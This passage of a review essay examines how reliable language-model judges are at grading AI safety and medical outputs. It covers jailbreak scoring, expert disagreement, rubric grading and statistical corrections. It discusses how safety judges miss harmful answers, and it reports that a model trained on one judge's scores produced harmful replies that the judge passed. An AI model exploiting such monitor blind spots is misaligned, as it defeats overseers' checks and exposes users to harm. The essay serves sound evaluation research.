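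None of these studies assessed whether an answer would harm a client, for instance by giving the wrong deadline for an appeal. We can infer that model judges will miss some serious legal errors, but not how many.

### Dangerous technical knowledge

Tone can mislead a judge that counts successful jailbreaks. Mu notes that an answer may contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, while a harmful answer may use neutral language. A judge that responds to menacing wording would count useless answers as dangerous and could miss a correct answer written in the neutral style of a textbook. Deliberately wrong answers fooled every judge that Panfilov and colleagues tried, and a model can produce the same kind of text by mistake.

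Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this argument early, in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*. They observed that many reported jailbreaks were really hallucinations: the model had stopped refusing, but its answer was false, incoherent or off topic. Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, first uses the HarmBench classifier, then runs further checks on the answers the classifier flags. Programs test whether the text is coherent and whether it uses the details in the request. The system runs any code in the answer in an isolated environment. For chemical and biological questions, a language model compares the answer with a reference from human experts.

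Without an expert reference, the model relies on its own knowledge, which may contain the same mistake as the answer. The extra checks also can't find harm that the HarmBench classifier missed, because they cover only answers that the classifier labels harmful.

A model's real danger depends on how often it complies and on how often the resulting answers would work:

rate of usable harmful answers = attack success rate × share of those answers that are correct and useful

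Suppose an older and a newer model each comply with 30% of dangerous requests. If 10% of the older model's harmful answers would work and 60% of the newer model's would, the two models give usable answers to 3% and 18% of the requests. A judge that measures only compliance would score the two models the same, even though the newer one gives usable answers six times as often.

Estimating the share of answers that would work requires a subject specialist. Specialists can also assess whether a competent person would notice and fix a mistake in an answer, and how much the answer adds to what textbooks already contain. They could write reference answers once for a judge model to use on thousands of outputs. But a correct reference answer would be dangerous to publish, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the judge model.

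Mei and colleagues make a good case for involving specialists, but it remains unclear how often model judges and specialists would disagree about answers from today's models.

### Can a judge apply a field's own safety rules?

A profession may define a safe answer differently from a general chatbot policy. Under the criteria that Reese and colleagues developed, for example, challenging a delusion is a fault, but a judge model might rate it as helpful because it corrects a false belief. A developer can put the profession's rule in the judge's prompt, but the judge may not apply it.

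Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 judges, three of them trained specifically for safety. They started with an ordinary policy covering five kinds of content, including misinformation and self-harm, and then changed it. Under one new version, all mentions of self-harm counted as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe. Under another, any mention of the five subjects counted as unsafe, even neutral information.

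On 779 prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the new policies, but they changed about 5% on average. Removing the ordinary policy from the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy, so a judge given a written policy can agree closely with human labels without using the policy.

Most judges could follow an unusual definition of safety. When the researchers declared that only ball sports were unsafe, most sorted a set of sports and educational texts without a mistake. But when the text was harmful in the usual sense and allowed under the sports rule, the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of cases wrong. In another test, the researchers kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with two numbered categories, and the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. Developers could also replace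 the labels this way, though the judges still changed fewer verdicts than they should have.

Adding facts to the prompt can also help. On 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Added facts could also keep a judge up to date with new drug names, for instance.

Alloula and colleagues changed general content rules rather than a profession's rules, so their results don't settle how a judge would handle the policy of a crisis line or a law firm. Jamil and Schmitt's medical study gives some reason for optimism, because GPT-4o's judgments closely matched the physicians' under a rule that was probably stricter than the model's built-in standard. That rule named specific things to look for, which may have made it easier to apply.

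Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and its ability to adapt to a new policy, so choosing the judge with the highest agreement on a standard benchmark won't solve the problem. A developer can test adaptability directly by having specialists label answers that are acceptable under a general policy but unsafe under their own, or the reverse. The judge then grades those answers with and without the specialists' policy in its prompt. If its verdicts barely change, it is applying its built-in standard.

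## How can expert judgement serve as the standard when experts disagree?

In a critical field, a safe answer is one that a competent practitioner would accept. For example, what good doctors tell parents determines whether a reply about a child's head injury must mention vomiting as a warning sign. Asking more models won't settle it, because models that learned from the same incomplete sources may all approve a reply without the warning. This is the argument for *expert grounding*, which uses qualified people's labels as the standard and a model judge to approximate them cheaply.

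*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how little extra judges add when they make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

 independent votes. With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. On 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong about 51. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no such item.

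The strongest objection is that experts are expensive, slow and inconsistent. In a South African hospital study, a panel of two specialists cost about $40 per case, and the researchers needed more than 10,000 gradings. Cost limits how many labels a tester can buy, but inconsistency is more serious because it casts doubt on the standard itself. If two doctors label the same answer differently, a model judge that disagrees with one of them may not be wrong.

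### How much do experts disagree?

In MedQADE, the German benchmark of short medical answers, Philipp and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.61 between pairs of physicians. The physicians could see a reference answer but did not discuss cases or practise together first.

HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would often agree by chance. The split rate therefore corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Physicians also disagree more about longer replies.

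Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or was random. Missing information was one identifiable cause. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was vague or lacked relevant facts, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine had no settled answer, they split on only 13.4%.

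Better-written test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. Testers should still keep some vague messages, because a safe chatbot needs to notice when a patient has left something out.

The most troubling evidence comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists, after a 90-minute practice session, to score 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities using a detailed rubric. The *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on ADHD.

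Interviews showed that some of the disagreement was about what a chatbot should do. One psychiatrist gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the chatbot said it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help. If one gives a 4 and the other a 2, the average is 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores hides a legitimate disagreement between professionals.

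This is good evidence against treating one panel's average as the truth, but it may overstate how much psychiatrists usually disagree. The researchers chose the three psychiatrists for their different specialties and approaches. The scores for potential harm also left little room for differences between replies (one psychiatrist averaged above 4.7 out of 5), which lowers the intraclass correlation. The paper is inconsistent about whether a 5 for harm is the best or the worst score, so its claim that the strictest psychiatrist also saw the most danger is doubtful.

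The boundaries dispute also suggests a partial solution. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on the answers to "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" They would still disagree about which of the two a safe reply needs, but that is a policy decision, which the organisation running the test can make openly and the judge can then apply.

### Why matching human agreement isn't enough

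Disagreement between experts limits how well any judge can score. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Even a perfect judge would agree with either expert only 90% of the time, so a judge with 85% agreement may be much better than it looks.

It may also be dangerous. Suppose 8 of every 100 answers contain a harmful drug interaction, and a judge misses all 8 but is right about the other 92. Its agreement with one expert is

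0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.836

The table compares the three cases, assuming that half of all answers are unsafe.

| Compared with one expert | Agreement | Kappa | Drug interactions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 82% | 0.64 | 90% |
| Perfect judge | 90% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Judge that misses every interaction | 84% | 0.67 | 0% |

The faulty judge agrees with an expert more often than another expert does. The experts' errors are spread across all kinds of answers, so a second expert will usually catch them, but the judge misses every interaction, no matter how many times it is run.

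Expert disagreement matters for interpreting studies in which models seem to outperform people. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Two specialists independently reviewed the full record of each case and then agreed on a diagnosis. They also scored one AI model's diagnosis of each case from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including the risk to the patient if treatment followed it. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored the same 300 AI diagnoses, and a separate human panel re-scored 30 of them. Both the AI judges and the panel saw the specialists' diagnosis but not the patient's record.

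The table shows how closely each matched the original specialists.

| | Diagnosis | List of alternatives | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, model judges | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rank correlation, re-scoring panel | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Kappa, model judges | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Kappa, re-scoring panel | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The judges did better than the human panel on every measure, but the kappas for safety were nearly equal. With only 30 cases, the human panel's rank correlation for safety could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.6, a range that includes the judges' 0.52. Averaging the three judges' scores also removes some random error.

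The judges were about one point stricter than the specialists on the five-point scale. When the researchers adjusted the judges' scores to match the specialists', the share of GPT-5.1's diagnoses that counted as a severe safety risk fell from 10% to less than 1%, even though they also raised the cut-off from 2 to 2.5. A judge can therefore put diagnoses in roughly the right order while greatly misstating how many are dangerous.

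The specialists' diagnoses weren't always right either. The most senior doctors reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten AI models scored higher than the original specialists when measured against the senior doctors' diagnoses. The cases were few and unusual, the senior doctors had seen the models' diagnoses, and the same three judges did the scoring. Still, the result is a good reason not to count every disagreement with an expert as a model error.

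Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *DistressBench* for replies to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Their three-judge panel had an average kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. They explicitly decline to conclude that the judges are more expert than the clinicians, because a majority vote of three is less noisy than one person's judgement.

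### Rubrics that experts write and models apply

One way to reduce disagreement is to have experts decide in advance what a good answer contains. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is the best-known example. Li and colleagues report in their review of 49 healthcare studies that 262 physicians took part in the project.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, describe how the grading works. Each conversation has its own list of criteria written by physicians, with a median of 12 for the questions these researchers used. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections earns 7 points in one conversation, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one costs 8 in another. GPT-4.1 receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides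 whether the reply meets it. The score is

score = points from all criteria met / maximum possible points

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against physicians' using *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while randomly guessing "met" as often as physicians chose it would score about 0.50. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 replies and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against each other. The grader therefore does about as well as a physician at a task on which physicians often disagree.

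The check covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. When Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Those criteria may be easier to grade because they are more concrete, but the physicians' verdicts don't show this.

A total score can also hide a harmful statement. Suppose a rubric has 60 positive points. A reply that earns 50 of them but loses 8 for recommending the double dose of warfarin scores 42/60, or 70%, which is higher than the 67% for a harmless reply that earns 40. Safety testers should therefore report harmful statements separately, as Agnoli and colleagues did. Where physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, GPT-4.1 found it in 22.2% of the overviews. The rubric would not deduct points for a dangerous claim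 that no physician had anticipated.

The physicians' criteria can be wrong too. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for not linking its criteria to medical evidence. *Position* (2026) used a language model, with some manual checking, to compare the criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline, 67 had none and 28 contradicted one. Most of the criteria therefore seem sound, but a few would penalise a model for following a guideline.

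*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) addresses expert disagreement by linking every medical criterion to a passage in a specific version of its source. Its automated grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 against the majority judgement of three physicians. Agreement was lower on whether a reply had applied the evidence properly to the patient, which still takes some clinical judgement.

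Criteria are slow to write, so Rein and colleagues had a model draft them from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then kept only 531 of 4,613 draft criteria unchanged and added 1,731 of their own. They clearly didn't just approve what the model wrote, which is encouraging, but the model's instructions had already fixed the seven areas the rubrics cover.

*DistressBench* also suggests that judges can find omissions if clinicians first list what a reply needs. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinicians had specified, such as a particular crisis service. DeLucia and colleagues' judges performed close to chance when they had to work out for themselves what was missing.

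### Training judges on doctors' guidelines

Experts can also define general qualities instead of writing criteria for each question. In *Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer for Fine-Grained Alignment in LLM-Based Medical Evaluation*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with doctors on guidelines for relevance, medical correctness and expression, each with three or four subdivisions. They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter judge for each quality. The researchers used AI assistance to produce the training labels for the system, HDCEval, but doctors labeled the 2,994 test samples.

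The researchers report a 23.92% improvement over PandaLM in how often the judge picked the same answer as the doctors. These are simple averages of their results across five kinds of medical task:

| Judge | Same choice as doctors, all qualities | Same choice, medical correctness | Reasons match doctors', medical correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 49% | 45% | 44% |
| MedLlama2, HDCEval's starting model | 56% | 51% | 53% |
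| GPT-4 | 71% | 67% | 72% |
| HDCEval | 75% | 73% | 78% |

PandaLM is a weak comparison because it was trained to judge general quality. HDCEval's lead over GPT-4 is only about four points, though that is impressive for such small models. Tests that removed two of HDCEval's training techniques don't show how much the doctors' guidelines contributed.

HDCEval leaves more to the judge model than HealthBench does. A guideline that requires factual accuracy doesn't list the accurate facts, so the model has to supply them. On medical correctness, the model still disagreed with the doctors on more than a quarter of the pairs.

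### Settling disagreements between experts

When experts disagree, a further expert can decide. Philipp and colleagues had two physicians label most questions independently, and a tenth physician added a vote only where the first two hadn't produced a majority. This is efficient. If each physician is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two of them disagree on 18% of answers, and the final label is right with probability

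0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.972

Having two physicians label each answer, and a third only when they disagree, is as accurate as having three label every answer, but it takes an average of 2.18 labels per answer instead of three. The remaining errors include the 1% of answers that both of the first two physicians get wrong, which nobody reviews. That share will be larger if doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

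The specialists in Johannesburg instead discussed each case after reviewing it alone. Discussion can bring up a fact that one of them missed, but a senior or more confident colleague may also win the argument when wrong. Keeping the original independent labels lets researchers check how often that happens.

If experts recheck their labels only where a model disagreed with them, corrections can only raise the model's score, and mistakes that the experts and the model share will stay in the data. To avoid this, testers should also have experts recheck a random sample of the cases where they and the model agreed.

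Adjudication doesn't resolve disputes like the one about boundaries, because the result depends on which psychiatrist casts the deciding vote. In such cases, testers should report the score under each psychiatrist's standard. If a model looks safe under one standard and unsafe under another, that difference is the most useful finding, and an averaged score would hide it.

### Deciding what to leave to the judge

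Experts can trust a judge on some criteria and not on others. Reese and colleagues rewrote definitions that people had applied inconsistently on practice examples, then validated each of their seven psychosis criteria separately. Their judges could take over checking for a missing referral to professional help, where agreement was nearly perfect, while people continued to check whether a reply embellished a delusion.

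Experts could also review only the uncertain cases, but somebody has to identify them. Philipp and colleagues found that most judges almost never express uncertainty. Simple predictors don't help much either. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. Their best predictor using features such as length and wording had an AUC of 0.58, and one using numerical representations of the text's meaning did no better than guessing.

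Disagreement between judges is a more promising signal, especially for finding badly written criteria. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning over patient records, judges disagreed most about criteria that an independent expert audit had also found too vague. The researchers sent these criteria back to experts for revision.

Sending experts only the cases on which model judges disagree takes a lot of expert time and can still miss errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all were wrong on 51. Experts would have to review the other 659, and they would still miss any of the 51 on which the judges all gave the same wrong label. A sensible policy would also send experts a random sample of the unanimous verdicts and every case in which a missed danger could kill someone.

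### Do regulators require expert validation?

Regulators increasingly ask for evidence about medical AI, but it is unclear whether any regulator or standards body specifically requires experts to validate an automated grader. Li and colleagues describe US Food and Drug Administration guidance on continuing to evaluate AI that changes after approval, and the EU AI Act's transparency and human-oversight rules for high-risk systems. Philipp and colleagues add that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires sufficient clinical evidence for the products it covers. As these papers describe them, the rules apply to the medical product, and none sets a minimum level of agreement between a model judge and clinicians.

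Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that sorts uses of model judges into three levels of clinical risk and covers validity, safety and accountability. It is a research proposal, so developers do not have to follow it.

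## Can statistics correct a judge's errors?

Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs, a judge's verdict on each, and enough money for experts to label a few hundred. If the developer needs to know how many outputs are unsafe, but not which ones, the experts' labels can correct the judge's count. The *Rogan-Gladen correction* adjusts the count using the judge's error rates, while *prediction-powered inference* adjusts it using the difference between the judge's and the experts' counts on the labeled sample.

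### Working backwards from the error rates

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A judge's flags are a mix of unsafe outputs that it caught and safe outputs that it wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

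*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies by precision, which corrects only for false alarms. This formula also corrects for harm the judge missed.

In *Know Thy Judge*, the HarmBench classifier missed 12% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 22% of safe ones. If it flags 30% of a new model's outputs, the corrected rate is

(0.30 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.22) = 12%

On the same answers retold as stories, the classifier missed 36% and wrongly flagged 14%. With those error rates, the same 30% implies

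(0.30 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.36 − 0.14) = 32%

The correction therefore holds only if the judge's error rates on the labeled answers carry over to the new outputs.

The error rates are also uncertain, since each comes from only 50 answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model judges and gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. By its formula, the 12% could be anywhere from 0% to about 25%, and the 32% from about 14% to 47%, no matter how many outputs the judge grades. Its rule for dividing the labeling work gives about three safe answers for every harmful one in the first case, because false alarms on the many safe outputs cause most of the uncertainty.

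The formula divides by Youden's J, a measure of judge quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, so a small J magnifies every error. A judge that is right 57% of the time on a balanced set, the average in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, has a J of 0.14. For that judge, an error of one percentage point in the estimated false positive rate can throw the corrected rate off by about seven points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge better than random guessing.

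The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula gives zero or a negative number for that batch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction on 65,704 pairs of items, sets negative results to zero. This convention is reasonable, but readers of a safety report could easily mistake the zero for a finding that nothing was wrong.

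### Measuring the gap on a sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't require the judge's error rates:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (expert label − judge label) on a labeled sample

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the 10,000 outputs. Experts label a random 400 of them and flag 44. The judge flagged 28 of the same 400, including 24 that the experts also flagged. On this sample, the judge's total is too low by 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 4% = 12%.

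The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / outputs labeled + variance of the judge's labels / all outputs)

The experts and the judge disagreed on 24 outputs, so the variance of the differences is 24/400 − 0.04² = 0.0584. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0584/400 + 0.0736/10,000), or 2.4 points.

The same data gives these results under each approach:

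| Method | Estimated unsafe rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 8.0% | ±0.5 points |
| Expert labels alone | 11.0% | ±3.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 12.9% | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 12.0% | ±2.4 points |

The uncorrected figure is probably the furthest from the truth. It looks the most precise because its margin ignores the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference gives a smaller margin than the expert labels alone, even though this judge misses nearly half of the unsafe outputs. To get the same margin without the judge, experts would have to label about 640 outputs instead of 400.

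*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when experts label a random sample of the outputs. Rogan-Gladen can even do worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when it beats using the same number of human labels alone. Their condition implies that a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs must be at least 96% accurate if 5% of outputs are unsafe, and about 99% accurate if 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

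Basic prediction-powered inference can also do worse than expert labels alone if the judge is bad enough. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number λ chosen to make the margin as small as possible. With a useless judge, λ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the expert labels. In the example, λ would be about 0.77 and the margin would barely change.

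*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that none of these methods can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades. Developers of the most capable models are often in this position.

The corrected rate also doesn't identify most of the unsafe outputs the judge missed. An estimate of 12% means about 1,200 unsafe outputs. About 690 of the 800 outputs the judge flagged are unsafe, so roughly 500 more remain among the 9,200 it passed. If the experts overlook a danger, the corrected rate will leave it out too.

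### Which labels can a tester reuse?

Experts are expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse old labels. With old labels, prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the share of unsafe outputs has changed, even if the judge's error rates haven't. Suppose 2% of a new model's outputs are unsafe, and the judge from the example flags 2.2%. Adding the 4-point gap from the old labels would give 6.2%, about three times the true rate, while Rogan-Gladen would give 2%. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

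But a judge's error rates often do change between models, and then Rogan-Gladen can be badly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers, comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in parentheses:

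| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

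In biology, Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true difference. PPI++ correctly put that model ahead but overstated its lead. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the tester could have caught the problem by checking J for each model. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead when the models were almost tied. Fiedler therefore treats a stable J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates safely.

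Biology was an extreme case, and the study didn't cover safety, but the same thing could happen when a developer tests a defence. In the earlier example of a defence that only adds caveats, the reported rate falls from 39% to 23% while the true rate stays at 40%. Correcting both figures with the original error rates gives 40% and 21%, which makes the false improvement slightly larger.

The safest approach is to have experts label a fresh random sample from every model under comparison. The sample must be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work applying these methods to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't affect what evaluators sample next. Red-teamers usually violate this assumption because they keep probing wherever they have found harm. Their labels are valuable for finding weaknesses but can't be used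 directly in either formula.

### When failures are rare

If experts check 300 outputs and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At a 1% rate, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would give 10,000 unsafe answers. The upper limit on the rate after *n* clean outputs is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean outputs.

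Kaur (2026) used this rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to work out what safety benchmarks can establish. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate. Comparing models takes more data, with about 3,700 requests per model needed to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 1%.

These limits assume that the requests are independent, but many benchmarks contain variations on the same few templates. The usual adjustment is

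effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of variations per template and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, 300 requests are worth about 88, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. The limits also assume that whoever checks the outputs misses nothing. If a judge that misses 45% of unsafe outputs flags none of 300 independent ones, the true rate could be about 1.8%.

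For very rare harms, Kaur recommends using attacks that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, rather than sending more requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean requests in a test for harm at a rate of 0.1%. To rely on this argument, a developer would have to test the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a test.

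A judge's errors are also harder to correct when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are unsafe, and the judge catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 outputs, most of them safe. To estimate the true rate of 0.1% with Rogan-Gladen, the tester has to subtract a false positive rate ten times as large. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 labeled safe outputs, more than the whole set contains.

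A better plan is to have experts read every flagged output and a random sample of the others. They would confirm 90 unsafe outputs among the flags. If they then read 3,000 unflagged outputs and found none that were unsafe, at most about 100 more unsafe outputs would probably remain. After about 4,100 labels, the tester would know the total number of unsafe outputs is probably between 90 and 190.

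### False alarms in a school product

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts who check MagicSchool's AI tools, which serve millions of messages a month to teachers and students. The company's model judges, which it calls evaluators, look for problems such as harmful content, factual errors and broken responses, and the analysts review what the judges flag. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the product hadn't changed. A second judge re-examined 140,000 failures collected over six months and confirmed only 6% of them.

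The team changed 21 evaluators by choosing a judge model for each and rewriting rubrics so that a response would fail only for clear and serious problems. For most evaluators, it also ran the same judge several times and flagged a response only if every run failed it. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Of the original flags, 24 (0.6%) were correct, compared with 43 (49%) of the new ones.

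This is a big practical improvement, but it is weak evidence that the evaluators catch dangerous responses. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for truncated or malformed text. The student-safety evaluator went from about 35 flags to six. The team also used the same cases to choose the new settings and measure the results. It checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand.

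To check for missed problems, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the new evaluators caught all of them. Because these examples were synthetic and the team had dropped any borderline ones, the perfect score doesn't show how many real failures the evaluators miss, especially subtle ones. Some evaluators were tested on only 12 examples, so their true catch rate could be as low as about 74% even for obvious failures.

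Requiring every run to agree makes misses more likely. If one run catches a borderline failure 90% of the time and the runs are independent, all three will catch it only 73% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because their evaluators work offline and other safeguards protect students directly. They say the rule would be inappropriate for front-line moderation.

### What a panel can cancel

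Suppose a panel grades harmful answers, 80% of which are ordinary, and each judge independently misses one in ten of the ordinary ones. The other 20% are in a style that every judge misreads as safe. A single judge then misses

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 28%

of the harmful answers. A majority vote of three judges misses 22%, and a majority vote of nine misses 20%. The vote removes almost all of the independent errors and none of the shared ones.

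*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on a second dataset it beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

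Choosing more accurate judges may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and judges that output only probabilities.

Safety judges share mistakes too. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that outputs the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. Jev made no confident false alarms to offset its confident misses in the total.

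The researchers also tested whether stronger judges could catch what Jev missed. Human annotators found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, all from a model trained with Jev's scores as its reward. No other language model the researchers tried as a judge, including frontier models, caught more than one of the ten. The sample is small, but it suggests that sending only a judge's uncertain cases to a stronger model can still let seriously harmful responses through.

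A tester can still use a panel by treating its majority verdict as a single judge's and correcting it with prediction-powered inference. Comparing the panel's verdicts with expert labels exposes shared errors that can't be detected from the judges' votes alone. A tester choosing between more judges and more expert labels should therefore usually choose the labels.
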